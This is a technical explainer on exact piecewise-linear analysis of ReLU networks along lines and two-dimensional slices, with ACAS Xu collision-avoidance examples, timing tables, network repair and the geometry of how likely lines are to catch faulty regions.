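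In *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs*, Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner (2025) worked out the constant for networks with one input. As the layers get wider, the expected number of breakpoints on the infinite line, divided by the number of units, tends to 1. A first-layer unit contributes exactly one breakpoint, since its input is a sloping straight line that crosses zero once. They showed that the input to a unit in any later layer also crosses zero once on average. A later layer can erase a breakpoint only if all its units are off at that point, which has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance for a layer of n units. Their formula also shows that the crossings cluster around the origin, so a short segment far from the origin will usually have fewer breakpoints than one of the same length near it.

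The theory does not fully rule out that training could push a network towards the worst case. Hanin and Rolnick tested this on networks trained to recognise the handwritten digits of MNIST. In each of six training runs, they counted the pieces along 100 infinite lines, each through the origin and a randomly chosen training image. Before training, the number of pieces was very close to the number of units. It dipped slightly early in training, rose again, and stayed within a small factor of its starting value through 20 passes over the data. The networks were small and fully connected, so the result may not hold for every design.

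Harder training tasks do not always produce more bends either. When Qi and colleagues trained small networks on randomly labelled points, adding points to memorise could sharply reduce the number of linear regions. In the most difficult cases, the networks also failed to form useful decision boundaries.

An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so by the rule of one breakpoint per unit, a long line should have a few hundred pieces. A computer can easily handle that many, but would struggle with 17.6 billion. The rule is only an average for random networks, but ExactLine does not depend on it. If a line has far more pieces than expected, the method takes longer, but its answer is still exact.

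### How long it takes

The published timings are for three convolutional networks of different sizes, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Sotoudeh and Thakur's 2021 paper on SyReNN, the program that includes ExactLine, reports the time for 100 lines through each network on an ordinary desktop processor. Their 2019 paper gives the average number of pieces, excluding some outliers, on lines from an all-black image to a test photograph.

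| Network | Average pieces per line | Time for 100 lines | Time per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,583 | 20.8 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Medium | 3,579 | 183.3 seconds | 1.8 seconds |
| Large | 14,065 | 615.5 seconds | 6.2 seconds |

The number of pieces accounts for only part of the running time. The medium network has 1.4 times as many pieces as the small one but takes almost nine times as long to analyse. This is probably because the program has to carry every breakpoint through the remaining layers, which takes more arithmetic in a bigger network. Sotoudeh and Thakur add that most units never switch along a given line, which is why the method often takes only seconds even on networks with more than 60,000 units.

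Carrying 14,000 breakpoints through a network takes roughly as much computation as running it on 14,000 evenly spaced samples, which could still miss a pocket.

In 2019, networks for ImageNet, a much larger collection of full-size photographs, were at the limit of what the method could handle. A single line could take more than an hour, mainly because of very large max-pooling layers, where the work for each window grows with the square of the window's size. Storing the activations for thousands of breakpoints also often took hundreds of gigabytes of memory. To reduce this, the program splits the line into shorter segments and processes them one at a time.

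ExactLine and SyReNN ran on ordinary processors, and both papers listed the use of graphics processors (GPUs), which perform many simple calculations at once, as future work. Others have since used GPUs, mostly for inputs of two or more dimensions. *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision* (Berzins, 2023) applies the same zero-crossing calculation to the edges of linear regions. If a unit's input has opposite signs at the two ends of an edge, interpolation gives the point where the unit switches. The program handles millions of regions, edges and corners in seconds on a consumer machine, but becomes impractical for networks with more than about eight inputs because the number of regions grows too fast.

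*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) analyses much larger networks by restricting the input to a two-dimensional slice. It took about seven minutes to find 1,000 linear regions in VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and 134 seconds to find 132,000 in a wide network with a single hidden layer. It also handles max-pooling. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) adds that GPUs can do all of SplineCam's work except the search that assembles the regions, even for networks of industrial size. These times do not translate directly to a line, which is a simpler problem, but they suggest that an hour per line on a large classifier is due more to the software of 2019 than to any limit of the approach.

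### Why the whole input space is so much harder

If exact analysis is this cheap on a line, one might hope to do the same for the entire input space and dispense with slices. The number of linear regions rules that out for all but tiny networks. In a second paper, Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, bounded the average number of regions in a random network. Their analysis suggests that a network with N units and n inputs has about Nⁿ/n! regions, as long as N is much larger than n. In their experiments, two-dimensional slices of MNIST networks started out with about N²/2 regions, as the formula predicts, and the number changed little during training. For a network with 300 units the estimates are:

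| Part of the input space | Formula | Estimated linear regions |
|---|---|---|
| Line | N | 300 |
| Two-dimensional slice | N²/2 | 45,000 |
| All five inputs | N⁵/120 | about 20 billion |

Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, ran into this growth when they tried to list every region of a network that predicts Californian house prices. The network has eight inputs and a single hidden layer of 128 units, so it divides any line through its input space into at most 129 pieces. For the whole space, the standard formula for 128 hyperplanes in general position gives about 1.5 trillion regions. Gaines and Bi stopped their search after 8 million. Counting regions is even harder for networks with many inputs. Berzins cites a digit classifier with 784 inputs and only 22 hidden units whose millions of regions took tens of hours to count on a server.

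Better software is unlikely to remove the obstacle. Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting a network's linear regions is #P-hard even with one hidden layer. It is therefore at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, a problem for which nobody expects to find a fast general method. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one linear region is NP-hard, or at least as hard as deciding whether such a formula has any solution. Showing that there is only one region requires ruling out a bend anywhere in the space. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can estimate the number of regions even to within an exponential factor.

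These are worst-case results, and many networks are easier. For example, a formula gives the count for the house-price network, because randomly placed hyperplanes almost never line up in special ways. But someone making a safety argument cannot assume that their network is an easy one. On a line, by contrast, ExactLine finds and counts all the pieces in polynomial time for any fixed number of layers.

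A result by Gaines and Bi helps explain why analysis along lines stays manageable. They treat two regions as neighbours if they share a face. In a network with l hidden layers of at most m units each, they show that the shortest route between any two regions crosses at most (m + 1)^l borders, however many inputs the network has. To prove this, they start from a straight path between the two regions and count the crossings layer by layer, much as in the bound on the number of pieces in a line.

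In their experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 16 units, going from two inputs to five raised the average number of regions from about 2,100 to about 5 million, while the longest of the shortest routes between regions changed little, from roughly 81 crossings to 71. A straight line can cross more borders than the shortest route, but the upper limit on its crossings also doesn't depend on the number of inputs. Following one path through a network with many inputs is therefore computationally feasible, although the path visits only a tiny share of the regions.

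### How new the method was

Sotoudeh and Thakur's ExactLine paper appeared at NeurIPS in December 2019. In the reviews published by the conference, one anonymous reviewer called the algorithm "simply an iterated application of the most straightforward way" of dividing a line, and found it hard to believe that nobody had used a similar strategy before.

The reviewer was right. Hanin and Rolnick's paper on lines came out in June of that year, and their MNIST counts were exact. They worked through each network one layer at a time, finding how the next layer splits each piece of the line, which is the core of ExactLine. Sotoudeh and Thakur themselves mention earlier work on one-dimensional inputs that did not describe in detail the algorithm used in its experiments. By 2026 the procedure was routine enough for Qi and colleagues to write it in eleven lines of pseudocode.

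Sotoudeh and Thakur mainly added a use for the pieces. Hanin and Rolnick were interested in the number of pieces as a measure of a network's complexity. Sotoudeh and Thakur used the pieces' positions to determine what a network does at every point of a line, and applied this to the aircraft networks and to image classifiers. They also worked out the max-pooling case and released a program that others could run. More generally, they pointed out that most methods for analysing networks cover a region with many dimensions and have to give up either speed or precision, whereas restricting the input to a line allows both. The reviewers disagreed about how valuable these contributions were. One called ExactLine an important and novel contribution, another thought its applications seemed limited, and the reviewer who had objected to the algorithm conceded that the applications might be useful to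 practitioners.

ExactLine's results are easier to trust because its algorithm is simple. If it reports a pocket, anyone can confirm it by running the network once at a point inside. A report that a line contains no pocket is harder to check, because it depends on the program having found every breakpoint. It is easier to verify that the program does this when each step is a single division.

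## The aircraft network plotted from samples, from exact lines and from exact planes

The usual picture of an ACAS Xu network is plotted from sampled points. In 2019, Sotoudeh and Thakur redrew it by analyzing the network exactly along lines and, in a companion paper, across a whole plane.

### Rays, arcs and a grid of lines

Sotoudeh and Thakur started from a head-on encounter. As in the usual plots, only the distance and bearing of the intruder varied.

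The researchers varied only the distance along the first line, which gives a ray on the map, and only the bearing along the second, which gives an arc. Both are straight lines in the network's input space, so ExactLine handles them the same way. The researchers plotted each line twice, once from ExactLine's pieces and once from samples. Then they computed many rays and arcs and overlaid them on one map, next to a sampled plot of the same area.

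The maps in Sotoudeh and Thakur's conference slides run from about 5,000 feet behind the ownship to 10,000 feet ahead of it, and 5,000 to 6,000 feet to either side. The network accepts distances up to 60,760 feet, so each map covers about 1.4 per cent of the disc of that radius around the ownship, but this is the part where the aircraft are closest.

The grid of lines is itself a kind of sample, because ExactLine computes nothing between the lines. Along each ray and arc, however, it determines the advisory at every point.

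Sotoudeh and Thakur do not say in the paper, its appendices or the slides how many samples their comparison plots used. This is a weakness, since any sampled plot will look bad if the grid is coarse enough. They did release their experiment scripts, so anyone who doubts the comparison can redraw it with a finer grid.

### The pockets and the band

The sampled map looks reasonable. It is mostly symmetric, and when the intruder is close enough, the network usually advises the ownship to turn away from it. The map gives a general idea of the network's behaviour, and a reader would probably not suspect that anything was missing.

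The exact plots match that general picture but show some odd details. On the line where only the distance changes, Sotoudeh and Thakur found a stretch of "strong left" inside a part that is otherwise "weak left". The sampled plot of the same line shows only "weak left" there. They report the same discrepancy for the line where the bearing changes. The full grid of lines contains several such pockets, some of "strong left" and some of "strong right", in areas where the network otherwise advises a weak turn in the same direction.

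A pocket of this kind changes the strength of the turn but not its direction. They also found a band of positions behind the ownship and to its left where the network advises "weak left". This looks more serious because it would turn the ownship towards the intruder. Nothing similar appears on the right. Sotoudeh and Thakur say the sampled plot was too coarse to reveal most of this behaviour.

The map alone doesn't show how dangerous the band is. If the grid keeps the head-on heading of the first line, an intruder behind the ownship has already passed it and the two aircraft are flying apart, so an advisory in the wrong direction need not lead to a collision. The map also shows only the network's advisories, not those of the lookup table that the network imitates, so we can't tell from it whether training introduced these features or the table already had them.

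A denser sample would have found the pockets too. One run of an ACAS Xu network takes about 13,000 multiplications, so a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points takes about 13 billion, and an ordinary processor can finish those in a few seconds. On this map the points would be 15 feet apart in one direction and 11 in the other. A pocket 150 feet across, or 1 per cent of the map's length, would contain about a hundred of them. Such a grid would hit any pocket large enough to see in a printed figure.

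Sampling can find these pockets, but choosing a grid that catches one is easy only after the exact plot has revealed it. The sampled plot looked plausible, and nothing in it indicated that a finer one was needed.

### From lines to polygons

Sotoudeh and Thakur removed the gaps between the lines by extending the method to flat two-dimensional patches. Their program, SyReNN, starts with one polygon that covers the whole patch and cuts it up, one network layer at a time, until the network is affine on every piece.

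The cutting rule works because an affine function that is positive at every corner of a convex polygon is positive everywhere inside it, and the same holds for negative values. The program therefore checks a unit's input only at the corners to determine whether the unit switches within the polygon. If the signs differ, the unit switches along a straight line that crosses the polygon's border at exactly two points. The program finds both points with the formula that ExactLine uses for a single line, adds them as new corners, and cuts the polygon in two.

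A square and two units are enough to show the steps. Let the corners be A (0, 0), B (1, 0), C (1, 1) and D (0, 1), and let a unit in the first layer have the input

z = 4x + 2y − 3.

At A, B, C and D this equals −3, 1, 3 and −1. The sign changes three quarters of the way from A to B, at P (0.75, 0), and three quarters of the way from C to D, at R (0.25, 1). The program cuts the square from P to R. The unit is inactive on the side that contains A and D, and active on the side that contains B and C.

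A unit in the second layer takes the first unit's output and subtracts 2. On the first side, the first unit's output is 0 everywhere, so the second unit's input is −2 at every corner and that side needs no cut. On the other side, the second unit's input is −2 at P, −1 at B, 1 at C and −2 at R. It reaches zero halfway from B to C, at S (1, 0.5), and a third of the way from C to R, at T (0.75, 1). A second cut, from S to T, separates a triangle at corner C.

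| Polygon | Corners | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left part | A, P, R, D | off | off |
| Middle part | P, B, S, T, R | on | off |
| Triangle | S, C, T | on | on |

A real layer has many units, so the program keeps a queue of polygons. It takes a polygon from the queue and looks for a unit whose input is positive at some of the polygon's corners and negative at others. If it finds one, it cuts the polygon in two and puts both parts back in the queue. If it finds none, the polygon is finished for that layer. After the last layer, each of the five scores is an affine function on each polygon, so the program can compute exactly where the network gives each advisory.

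Programs usually store a polygon as either a list of corners or a list of inequalities, one for each side. Corners make it easier to pass the polygon through an affine layer, because the program can apply the layer to each corner. Inequalities usually make cutting easier, because a cut only adds one inequality to the list. In two dimensions, however, cutting is also easy with corners, since a cut creates only two new ones. SyReNN therefore stores the corners, in counter-clockwise order so that each neighbouring pair gives an edge.

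In three dimensions, a list of corners no longer shows which of them share an edge or a face, so the program would need to record all the edges and faces separately and update that record at every cut. Sotoudeh and Thakur experimented with versions for higher dimensions and found the overhead of this bookkeeping too high. Even in two dimensions, the number of polygons could grow exponentially in the worst case, but they did not see this in practice.

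### Eight slices of the aircraft network

Sotoudeh and Thakur computed eight slices of an ACAS Xu network, again varying distance and bearing. The slices covered four headings, each with a slow and a fast pair of speeds. They ran the program on 16 processor cores. The last three columns of the table give the times for DeepPoly, the method they compared with the program.

| Slice | Linear regions | Exact method (seconds) | DeepPoly, 25 × 25 cells | DeepPoly, 55 × 55 cells | DeepPoly, 100 × 100 cells |
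|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on, slow | 33,200 | 10.9 | 9.1 | 43.2 | 141.3 |
| Head-on, fast | 30,769 | 10.2 | 8.2 | 39.0 | 128.0 |
| Perpendicular, slow | 37,251 | 12.5 | 9.2 | 42.9 | 141.7 |
| Perpendicular, fast | 33,931 | 11.4 | 8.2 | 39.2 | 127.5 |
| Opposite, slow | 36,743 | 12.1 | 9.8 | 46.7 | 152.5 |
| Opposite, fast | 38,965 | 13.0 | 9.5 | 45.2 | 147.3 |
| Negative perpendicular, slow | 36,037 | 11.9 | 9.5 | 45.0 | 146.4 |
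| Negative perpendicular, fast | 33,208 | 10.9 | 8.3 | 39.5 | 130.2 |

Each of the eight slices has between 68 and 87 per cent of the 45,000 regions that Hanin and Rolnick's formula predicts for a random network of this size. Training evidently did not bring the number of regions anywhere near the worst case, at least on these slices. The analysis processes regions at a nearly constant rate of about 3,000 a second.

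The exact plane confirms the features that the lines suggested. It shows the full outlines of the pockets and the band, and an asymmetry in the boundary between "strong left" and "strong right". A plane also covers paths that no single line can follow. When an intruder flies straight past the ownship, its distance and bearing change at varying rates, so its path is curved in the network's input space. The whole path still lies in the plane if the intruder's heading and speed match the values fixed in the plane.

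An image of an exact slice is still made of pixels. If the map is 15,000 feet long and the image is 1,000 pixels wide, each pixel covers 15 feet, so a pocket five feet across may not be visible. The pocket is still in the program's list of polygons, so searching that list for unexpected advisories is a safer way to find small pockets than looking at the image.

### Bounds instead of exact values

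DeepPoly, which Gagandeep Singh and colleagues published in 2019, bounds a network's outputs instead of computing them exactly. Given a region of inputs, it returns two affine functions for each score, one that the score never falls below in that region and one that it never exceeds. If the bounds at an input allow only one advisory to win, that advisory is certain. Otherwise DeepPoly cannot determine the advisory, and the plot is white at that point.

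Over a large region these bounds are very loose. When Sotoudeh and Thakur applied DeepPoly to a whole slice, it could not determine the advisory anywhere. They then divided the slice into square cells and ran DeepPoly on each cell. With 25 by 25 cells, most of the interesting part of the map was still white. With 100 by 100 cells, the main areas became recognisable, but the boundaries remained imprecise and DeepPoly took 11 to 13 times as long as the exact method. It was faster only on the coarsest grid, where it left most of the interesting area undecided.

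The comparison may even overstate DeepPoly's performance, because the test that Sotoudeh and Thakur describe for reading an advisory off the bounds is too lenient. They reverse the signs of the network's final layer so that the highest score wins, and they accept an advisory if it wins both when every score is at its lower bound and when every score is at its upper bound. If A's score lies between 1 and 6 and B's between 0 and 5, A passes this test by 1 to 0 and 6 to 5, but the true scores could still be 1 for A and 5 for B. A strict test using these bounds would have to compare A's lower bound with B's upper bound, and it would leave more of the map white.

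DeepPoly was built for a different job, so this doesn't make it a poor tool. Its designers wanted quick yes-or-no answers about small regions with many dimensions, such as whether a classifier gives the same label to every image within a small distance of a photograph. SyReNN cannot handle such regions. Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that they used DeepPoly beyond its intended purpose when they mapped large regions of a two-dimensional slice with it.

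Unlike sampling, DeepPoly could also show where it might have missed a pocket. With a strict test, its plot would be white wherever it could not determine the advisory, so any pocket it missed would be in a white area.

### SplineCam and larger networks

In 2023 Humayun and colleagues released SplineCam, which computes the same kind of exact slice as SyReNN but does not cut a polygon along one unit's line at a time. It draws the lines of all the units in a layer across the polygon at once, calculates every point where they cross one another or the polygon's border, and then identifies the smaller polygons they enclose.

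For this last step, the program treats the crossings and the segments between them as a graph. It picks a segment and finds the shortest path between its ends that doesn't use the segment itself. The path and the segment together form the border of one linear region. The search then continues from the other segments of that border. Each interior segment separates two regions, so the program uses it twice, once in each direction. When it has found all the regions, it moves on to the next layer and repeats the process inside each region.

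This search is the only part of the work that does not run on a graphics processor, and in the released version it uses only one thread. The regions are simple, with an average of four sides in the networks that Humayun and colleagues measured.

The timings already given work out to about 1,000 regions a second for the wide network with one hidden layer, but only two or three for VGG16. Computation time grows in proportion to the area of the slice. For a large image classifier, an exact slice is therefore practical only for a fairly small patch around a few images.

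A single pixel means very little, so an image classifier has no two obvious inputs to vary. But any three images define a plane, and every point on it is a weighted blend of the three. Humayun and colleagues used such planes to follow a cat classifier during training. The boundary between Egyptian and tabby cats barely moved between the 50th and 100th passes over the training data, then shifted suddenly before the 150th. On one of the planes, it moved outside the plotted area. The boundary stayed roughly in place from the 200th pass to the 300th.

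Because SplineCam computes the boundary exactly, one can also pick points on it and view them as images. Sampling can get close to a boundary once it has found one, but these points lie on it to within the computer's precision. On the boundary between tops and trousers, Humayun and colleagues found ambiguous images with features of both, as one would hope. On the boundary between the digits 2 and 3, some of the images were plainly 3s, which suggests that the classifier had put the boundary in the wrong place.

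They also compared two designs on the same slice. A fully connected network for handwritten digits had 318 linear regions there, while a convolutional one with slightly fewer parameters had 8,814. For pictures of clothing, the numbers were 1,364 and 28,222. A convolutional network reuses the same weights at many positions in the image, so each set of weights cuts the slice many times. The computation needed for an exact slice is therefore hard to predict from the parameter count alone.

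Sotoudeh and Thakur described their exact polygon method for two-dimensional slices in 2019 and published SyReNN as a tool in 2021. Humayun and colleagues cite neither, and they present SplineCam as the first provably exact method for computing a network's geometry, including its decision boundary, over a chosen region. For two-dimensional slices, the earlier work makes that claim incorrect. They also make a narrower claim, that SplineCam is the first exact method that is fast, scales up and works on slices of many kinds of network. This is easier to defend, since SyReNN's published slices were of much smaller networks.

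Both programs handle slices of at most two dimensions. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning*, a later survey by three of SplineCam's four authors, still lists an efficient extension to higher-dimensional slices as future work.

### Repairing the network

An engineer who has an exact map of a pocket will want to remove it. Training the network further on a finite set of examples from the pocket may not be enough, because the network could learn the right advisory at every example and still give the wrong one somewhere between them. Sotoudeh and Thakur used the polygons to get around this problem.

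Changing a weight during the repair normally moves the borders of the linear regions as well as changing the scores inside them, so the old polygons no longer apply. To keep the polygons fixed, Sotoudeh and Thakur gave the network two sets of weights. The original set determines which units are on or off, and therefore where the polygons lie. The second set starts as a copy of the first and produces the scores, and the repair changes only this set.

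With the polygons fixed, a condition on infinitely many inputs reduces to conditions at finitely many corners. The scores are affine on each polygon, so if the network gives the desired advisory at every corner, it gives that advisory everywhere inside. A typical repair still involves well over 30,000 corners.

The method then changes one weight at a time. With the other weights fixed, the scores at a corner change in proportion to the change in that weight, so the changes that work for each corner form a range. Suppose the range is −0.2 to 0.5 for one corner, 0.1 to 0.9 for a second, and −0.4 to 0.3 for a third. Any change from 0.1 to 0.3 works for all three. With thousands of corners, there may be no change that works for all of them, so the program looks for one that works for as many as possible. It does this for each weight in a layer, makes the best single change, and starts again.

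Sotoudeh and Thakur tried three repairs. One was meant to remove the pockets, another to replace "weak left" with "weak right" in the band behind the ownship, and the last to make the boundary between "strong left" and "strong right" symmetric. Changing five of the network's roughly 13,000 weights was enough to meet nearly all the conditions in most cases. Finding each change took 5 to 24 seconds on average. They then checked each repaired network on a second slice, where both aircraft flew 50 kilometres per hour faster.

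| Repair | Conditions met on the repaired slice, before and after | Conditions met on the faster slice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Pockets | 99.6% → 99.994% | 99.3% → 99.7% |
| Band | 99.6% → 99.98% | 99.7% → 99.8% |
| Symmetry | 88.5% → 97.0% | 88.9% → 95.6% |

The percentages start high because most of the conditions only require the network to keep the advisories it already gives, so the share of conditions it fails is more informative. On the repaired slice, the pocket repair removed almost all of the failures, cutting that share from 0.4 to 0.006 per cent. On the faster slice, it cut the share by only about half, from 0.7 to 0.3 per cent. The band repair carried over less well, with the share falling from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, although these figures are rounded and the true improvement could be larger or smaller. The symmetry repair carried over best in relative terms, removing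 about three quarters of the failures on the first slice and 60 per cent on the second.

The faster slice is also not a very demanding test. The extra 50 kilometres per hour is about 46 feet per second, less than 5 per cent of the range the network accepts for either aircraft's speed. The heading did not change. How the repairs affect a crossing encounter, or one at twice the speed, is unknown.

The symmetry repair did some damage on the nearby, faster slice, where it created a small pocket of "strong right" inside a region that was otherwise "weak left". Sotoudeh and Thakur could see this new pocket only because they had also computed an exact plot of that slice.

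## Which regions lines catch and which they still miss

A grid of exactly analyzed lines has gaps, just as a grid of points does. How large a region can fit in those gaps depends on the region's shape and on how many inputs the network has.

### Points and lines in a plane

Exact analysis along a line detects every region the line crosses, however narrow, whereas testing a single point detects a region only if the point lies inside it. Analysis along a set of lines therefore misses only the regions that lie entirely between them.

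Parallel lines spaced h apart catch every connected region that extends more than h across them. Because the region is connected, the positions it covers, measured at right angles to the lines, form one unbroken stretch, and a stretch longer than h must include the position of a line. A region in two separate parts could be missed, because the parts could lie on opposite sides of a line without touching it.

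For example, a square with sides of length 1 might contain a square pocket with sides of 0.004, parallel to the large square's edges. If a search pattern with a spacing of 0.01 is laid over the square and shifted by a random amount, the pocket has a 0.4 chance in each direction of covering one of the pattern's positions. A grid of points hits the pocket only if this happens in both directions, but a family of parallel lines hits it if this happens in the direction perpendicular to the lines. Two crossing families both miss with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

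| Search pattern | Number of points or lines | Chance of hitting the pocket |
|---|---|---|
| Grid of points, 0.01 apart | 10,000 | 0.16 |
| Horizontal lines, 0.01 apart | 100 | 0.40 |
| Horizontal and vertical lines, 0.01 apart | 200 | 0.64 |
| Horizontal lines, 0.005 apart | 200 | 0.80 |

The two crossing families do worse than a single family with the same total of 200 lines because they sometimes both hit the pocket, and the second hit adds nothing. Geologists face the same choice when they search for buried ore along lines. *Target intersection probabilities for parallel-line and continuous-grid types of search* (McCammon, 1977) found that parallel lines are more likely than an equivalent square grid to hit an elongated target shorter than the line spacing, but that the grid does better for longer targets.

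Suppose the pocket is a thin band, 0.5 long and 0.0001 thick, that runs parallel to the horizontal lines. The 200 horizontal lines have only a 0.02 probability of hitting it, but vertical lines 0.01 apart are certain to cross it. Any connected region that neither set of lines crosses must fit inside one cell of the grid, so it is less than 0.01 wide in both directions.

### The same comparison at equal cost

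Analysing one line exactly takes far more computation than evaluating one sample. If a line through an aircraft network has about 300 pieces, analysing it takes roughly as much computation as running the network 300 times. The 200 crossing lines take about as much as 60,000 samples, enough for a grid of 245 by 245 points.

| Region | 245 × 245 points | 200 crossing lines |
|---|---|---|
| Square pocket, side 0.004 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
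| Square pocket, side 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Band, 0.5 long and 0.0001 thick | 0.02 | 1 |

For the same amount of computation, points are more likely than lines to find the original pocket. Lines do better when the pocket is very small or very thin. For randomly placed points and lines, the two methods do equally well when the size of a square or cubic pocket is about one divided by the number of pieces per line, here 1/300 of the range. This holds for any number of inputs, because a line always removes exactly one dimension from the search. Lines therefore have less of an advantage when the network bends more often, as in a large image classifier with thousands of pieces per line.

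### Lines at random angles

In 1868, Crofton, in *On the Theory of Local Probability*, worked out how often random lines in a plane hit a region. By "random" he meant that every direction is equally likely and that the lines in each direction are spread evenly over the plane. Suppose one convex region lies inside another. A random line that crosses the outer region also crosses the inner one with probability

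perimeter of the inner region / perimeter of the outer region.

The number of evenly spread lines that hit a convex shape from one direction is proportional to the shape's breadth as seen from that direction. Averaged over all directions, this breadth equals the shape's perimeter divided by π, and the π cancels in the ratio of two shapes' average breadths.

The 0.004 pocket has a perimeter of 0.016 and the large square a perimeter of 4, so a random line across the square hits the pocket with probability 0.004. A random point hits it with probability 0.000016, which is 250 times lower. For the thin band, the probabilities are 0.25 for a line and 0.00005 for a point. If a connected region is not convex, Crofton's formula uses the length of a string pulled tight around it instead of its perimeter. A line is therefore as likely to hit a crescent as the filled-in shape the string encloses.

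The rule requires random directions. Leinster (2010), in *What is Integral Geometry?*, illustrates this with two short line segments placed at random. If both are horizontal, they meet with probability zero, but if one is horizontal and the other vertical, the probability is positive. For the same reason, the horizontal lines nearly always miss the horizontal band.

Random angles are not best for every search. In *k-d Darts*, Ebeida, Patney and colleagues (2013) compared points, lines and higher-dimensional flats as ways to measure small regions. They found that inside a square, lines parallel to the sides measured them more accurately than lines at random angles. They explain that random-angle lines are shorter on average because some only clip a corner of the square.

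By Crofton's result, if the pocket's orientation is unknown, a line parallel to the sides of the large square hits the pocket with an average probability of 0.016/π, or about 0.0051, compared with 0.004 for a line at a random angle.

### Five inputs

If an ACAS Xu network's five inputs are each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and a pocket spans 0.004 of each range, a grid of points spaced 0.01 apart hits the pocket with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%, because a point must fall within the pocket's range on all five inputs. A family of lines that fixes four inputs at the grid's values and varies the fifth only has to match the pocket on those four, so it hits with probability 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%.

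| Search pattern, spacing 0.01 | Number of points or lines | Chance of hitting the pocket |
|---|---|---|
| Grid of points | 10 billion | 0.010 |
| One family of lines | 100 million | 0.026 |
| Five families through the same grid points | 500 million | 0.087 |
| Five families, each shifted independently | 500 million | 0.12 |

The last two rows use the same number of lines. When the families share grid points, five lines meet at each one, so all five hit the same pocket around that point. Shifting the families independently reduces this overlap without adding lines. Ebeida and colleagues also choose the position of each line independently. They note that among regions of equal volume, a cube is the hardest for lines parallel to the axes to hit.

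Exact analysis on planes would raise the probability further, to about 0.32, using ten families of planes, one for each pair of inputs, all through the same grid points. But that requires ten million planes. At 11 seconds each, as in the aircraft slices, the computation would take about three and a half years on 16 processor cores.

Lines are best at catching regions that are thin in only one direction. A grid of ten billion points can miss a narrow band of distances where the advisory is wrong, but a single line that varies the distance over its full range must cross that band.

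The guarantee does not hold if the band is narrow in two inputs. Suppose the advisory is wrong only when both the distance and the bearing lie in certain narrow ranges, whatever the heading and the two speeds. Every line in the five families fixes the distance, the bearing or both. If the narrow ranges fall between the grid positions, all 500 million lines on that grid miss the region. The missed region can fill almost 0.0001 of the input space.

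In a plane, crossing lines enclose cells that a connected region cannot leave without touching a line. With three or more inputs, lines do not enclose cells, and a region can pass between them. Even for round regions, lines are only slightly better than grid points. In five dimensions, a ball that misses every grid point can be almost 2.24 times as wide as the grid spacing, and a ball that misses every line can be almost twice as wide as the spacing.

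Random lines also become less likely to hit a pocket as the number of dimensions grows. Crofton's rule extends to higher dimensions with surface area in place of perimeter, so a random line hits a cubic pocket of side s with probability s in a plane and s⁴ in five dimensions. The table shows how wide a pocket can be, as a share of each input's range, and still have a 5 per cent chance of being missed by 1,000 random points or by 1,000 random lines.

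| Search | Two inputs | Five inputs | 3,072 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random points | 0.055 | 0.31 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 random lines | 0.003 | 0.23 | 0.998 |

With two inputs, sampling along lines instead of at points shrinks the side of the largest pocket that could plausibly be missed by a factor of 18. With five inputs the factor is only 1.3, and with the 3,072 inputs of a small colour photograph, lines make practically no difference.

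Lines are still useful in higher dimensions. Exact analysis along a line also gives the length of the line that lies inside a region, so averaging this length over many lines gives an estimate of the region's volume. Ebeida and colleagues used this to estimate the size of failure regions that filled 0.00001 or 0.0000001 of the input space. For both of their test functions, lines took less time than points to reach the same accuracy in up to 15 dimensions. However, those functions had simple formulas, so analysing a line took much less computation than it does for a neural network.

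### Choosing the lines

Lines cover so little of the input space that the choice of lines matters a great deal. A sweep varies one physical quantity and holds the others fixed. An engineer can use it to find, for example, how close an intruder must come before the network advises a strong turn. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest checking whether that distance is roughly the same on both sides of the aircraft. The result is in feet or degrees, so a surprising one is easy to interpret. But a sweep covers only one combination of the other inputs, and it can miss a fault that depends on two or more of them.

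A line segment between two known inputs can vary all the input variables at once. For an aircraft network, each end could be a recorded encounter. If the network gives different advisories at the two ends, the segment must cross the decision boundary. If it gives the same advisory at both ends, any other advisory in between is worth checking.

Bearings of 170 and −170 degrees are only 20 degrees apart, both almost directly behind the ownship, but the straight segment between those two numbers passes through 0, which is dead ahead. Following the shorter arc takes two segments, one from 170 to 180 degrees and the other from −180 to −170.

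For image classifiers, random directions are a poor way to find the nearest boundary. If the boundary near an image is flat, a line at an angle φ to the shortest route reaches it after 1/cos φ times the shortest distance. With n inputs, cos φ for a random direction is typically only about 1/√n, so with 2,500 inputs the line travels roughly 50 times the shortest distance. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives an example of a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs whose robustness to random noise is at least 15 times its robustness to the most damaging change.

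Searching random planes instead of random lines helps only a little. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends the comparison to random subspaces of any dimension, using the smallest change within each subspace that alters the answer. For a flat boundary and a classifier with 2,500 inputs, the typical distance to the boundary is about 50 times the minimum along a random line and about 35 times the minimum within a random plane. With five inputs, the distance along a random line is typically only about 2.2 times the minimum.

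*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) shows the effect in two-dimensional slices of one network's boundary near a single input. The boundary looks strongly curved or flat depending on which directions span the slice. When both directions are random, the boundary is very far from the input, so such a slice could easily make the network seem safer than it is.

An adversarial attack gives a more useful direction by searching for a small change to an input that alters the network's answer. If the attack succeeds, the line from the original input to the altered one must cross the boundary, and exact analysis shows where. But the attack selects directions that lead to errors, so the share of such lines with errors doesn't measure how common errors are elsewhere. Sweeps chosen by an engineer have a similar limitation. Only lines drawn at random support the probabilities in the tables above.

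### How far the result extends beyond the line

Sotoudeh and Thakur write that analysing infinitely many points with ExactLine "provides more confidence in the interpretation of the decision boundaries". This is an understatement for the lines themselves, where the boundaries are known with certainty apart from rounding errors.

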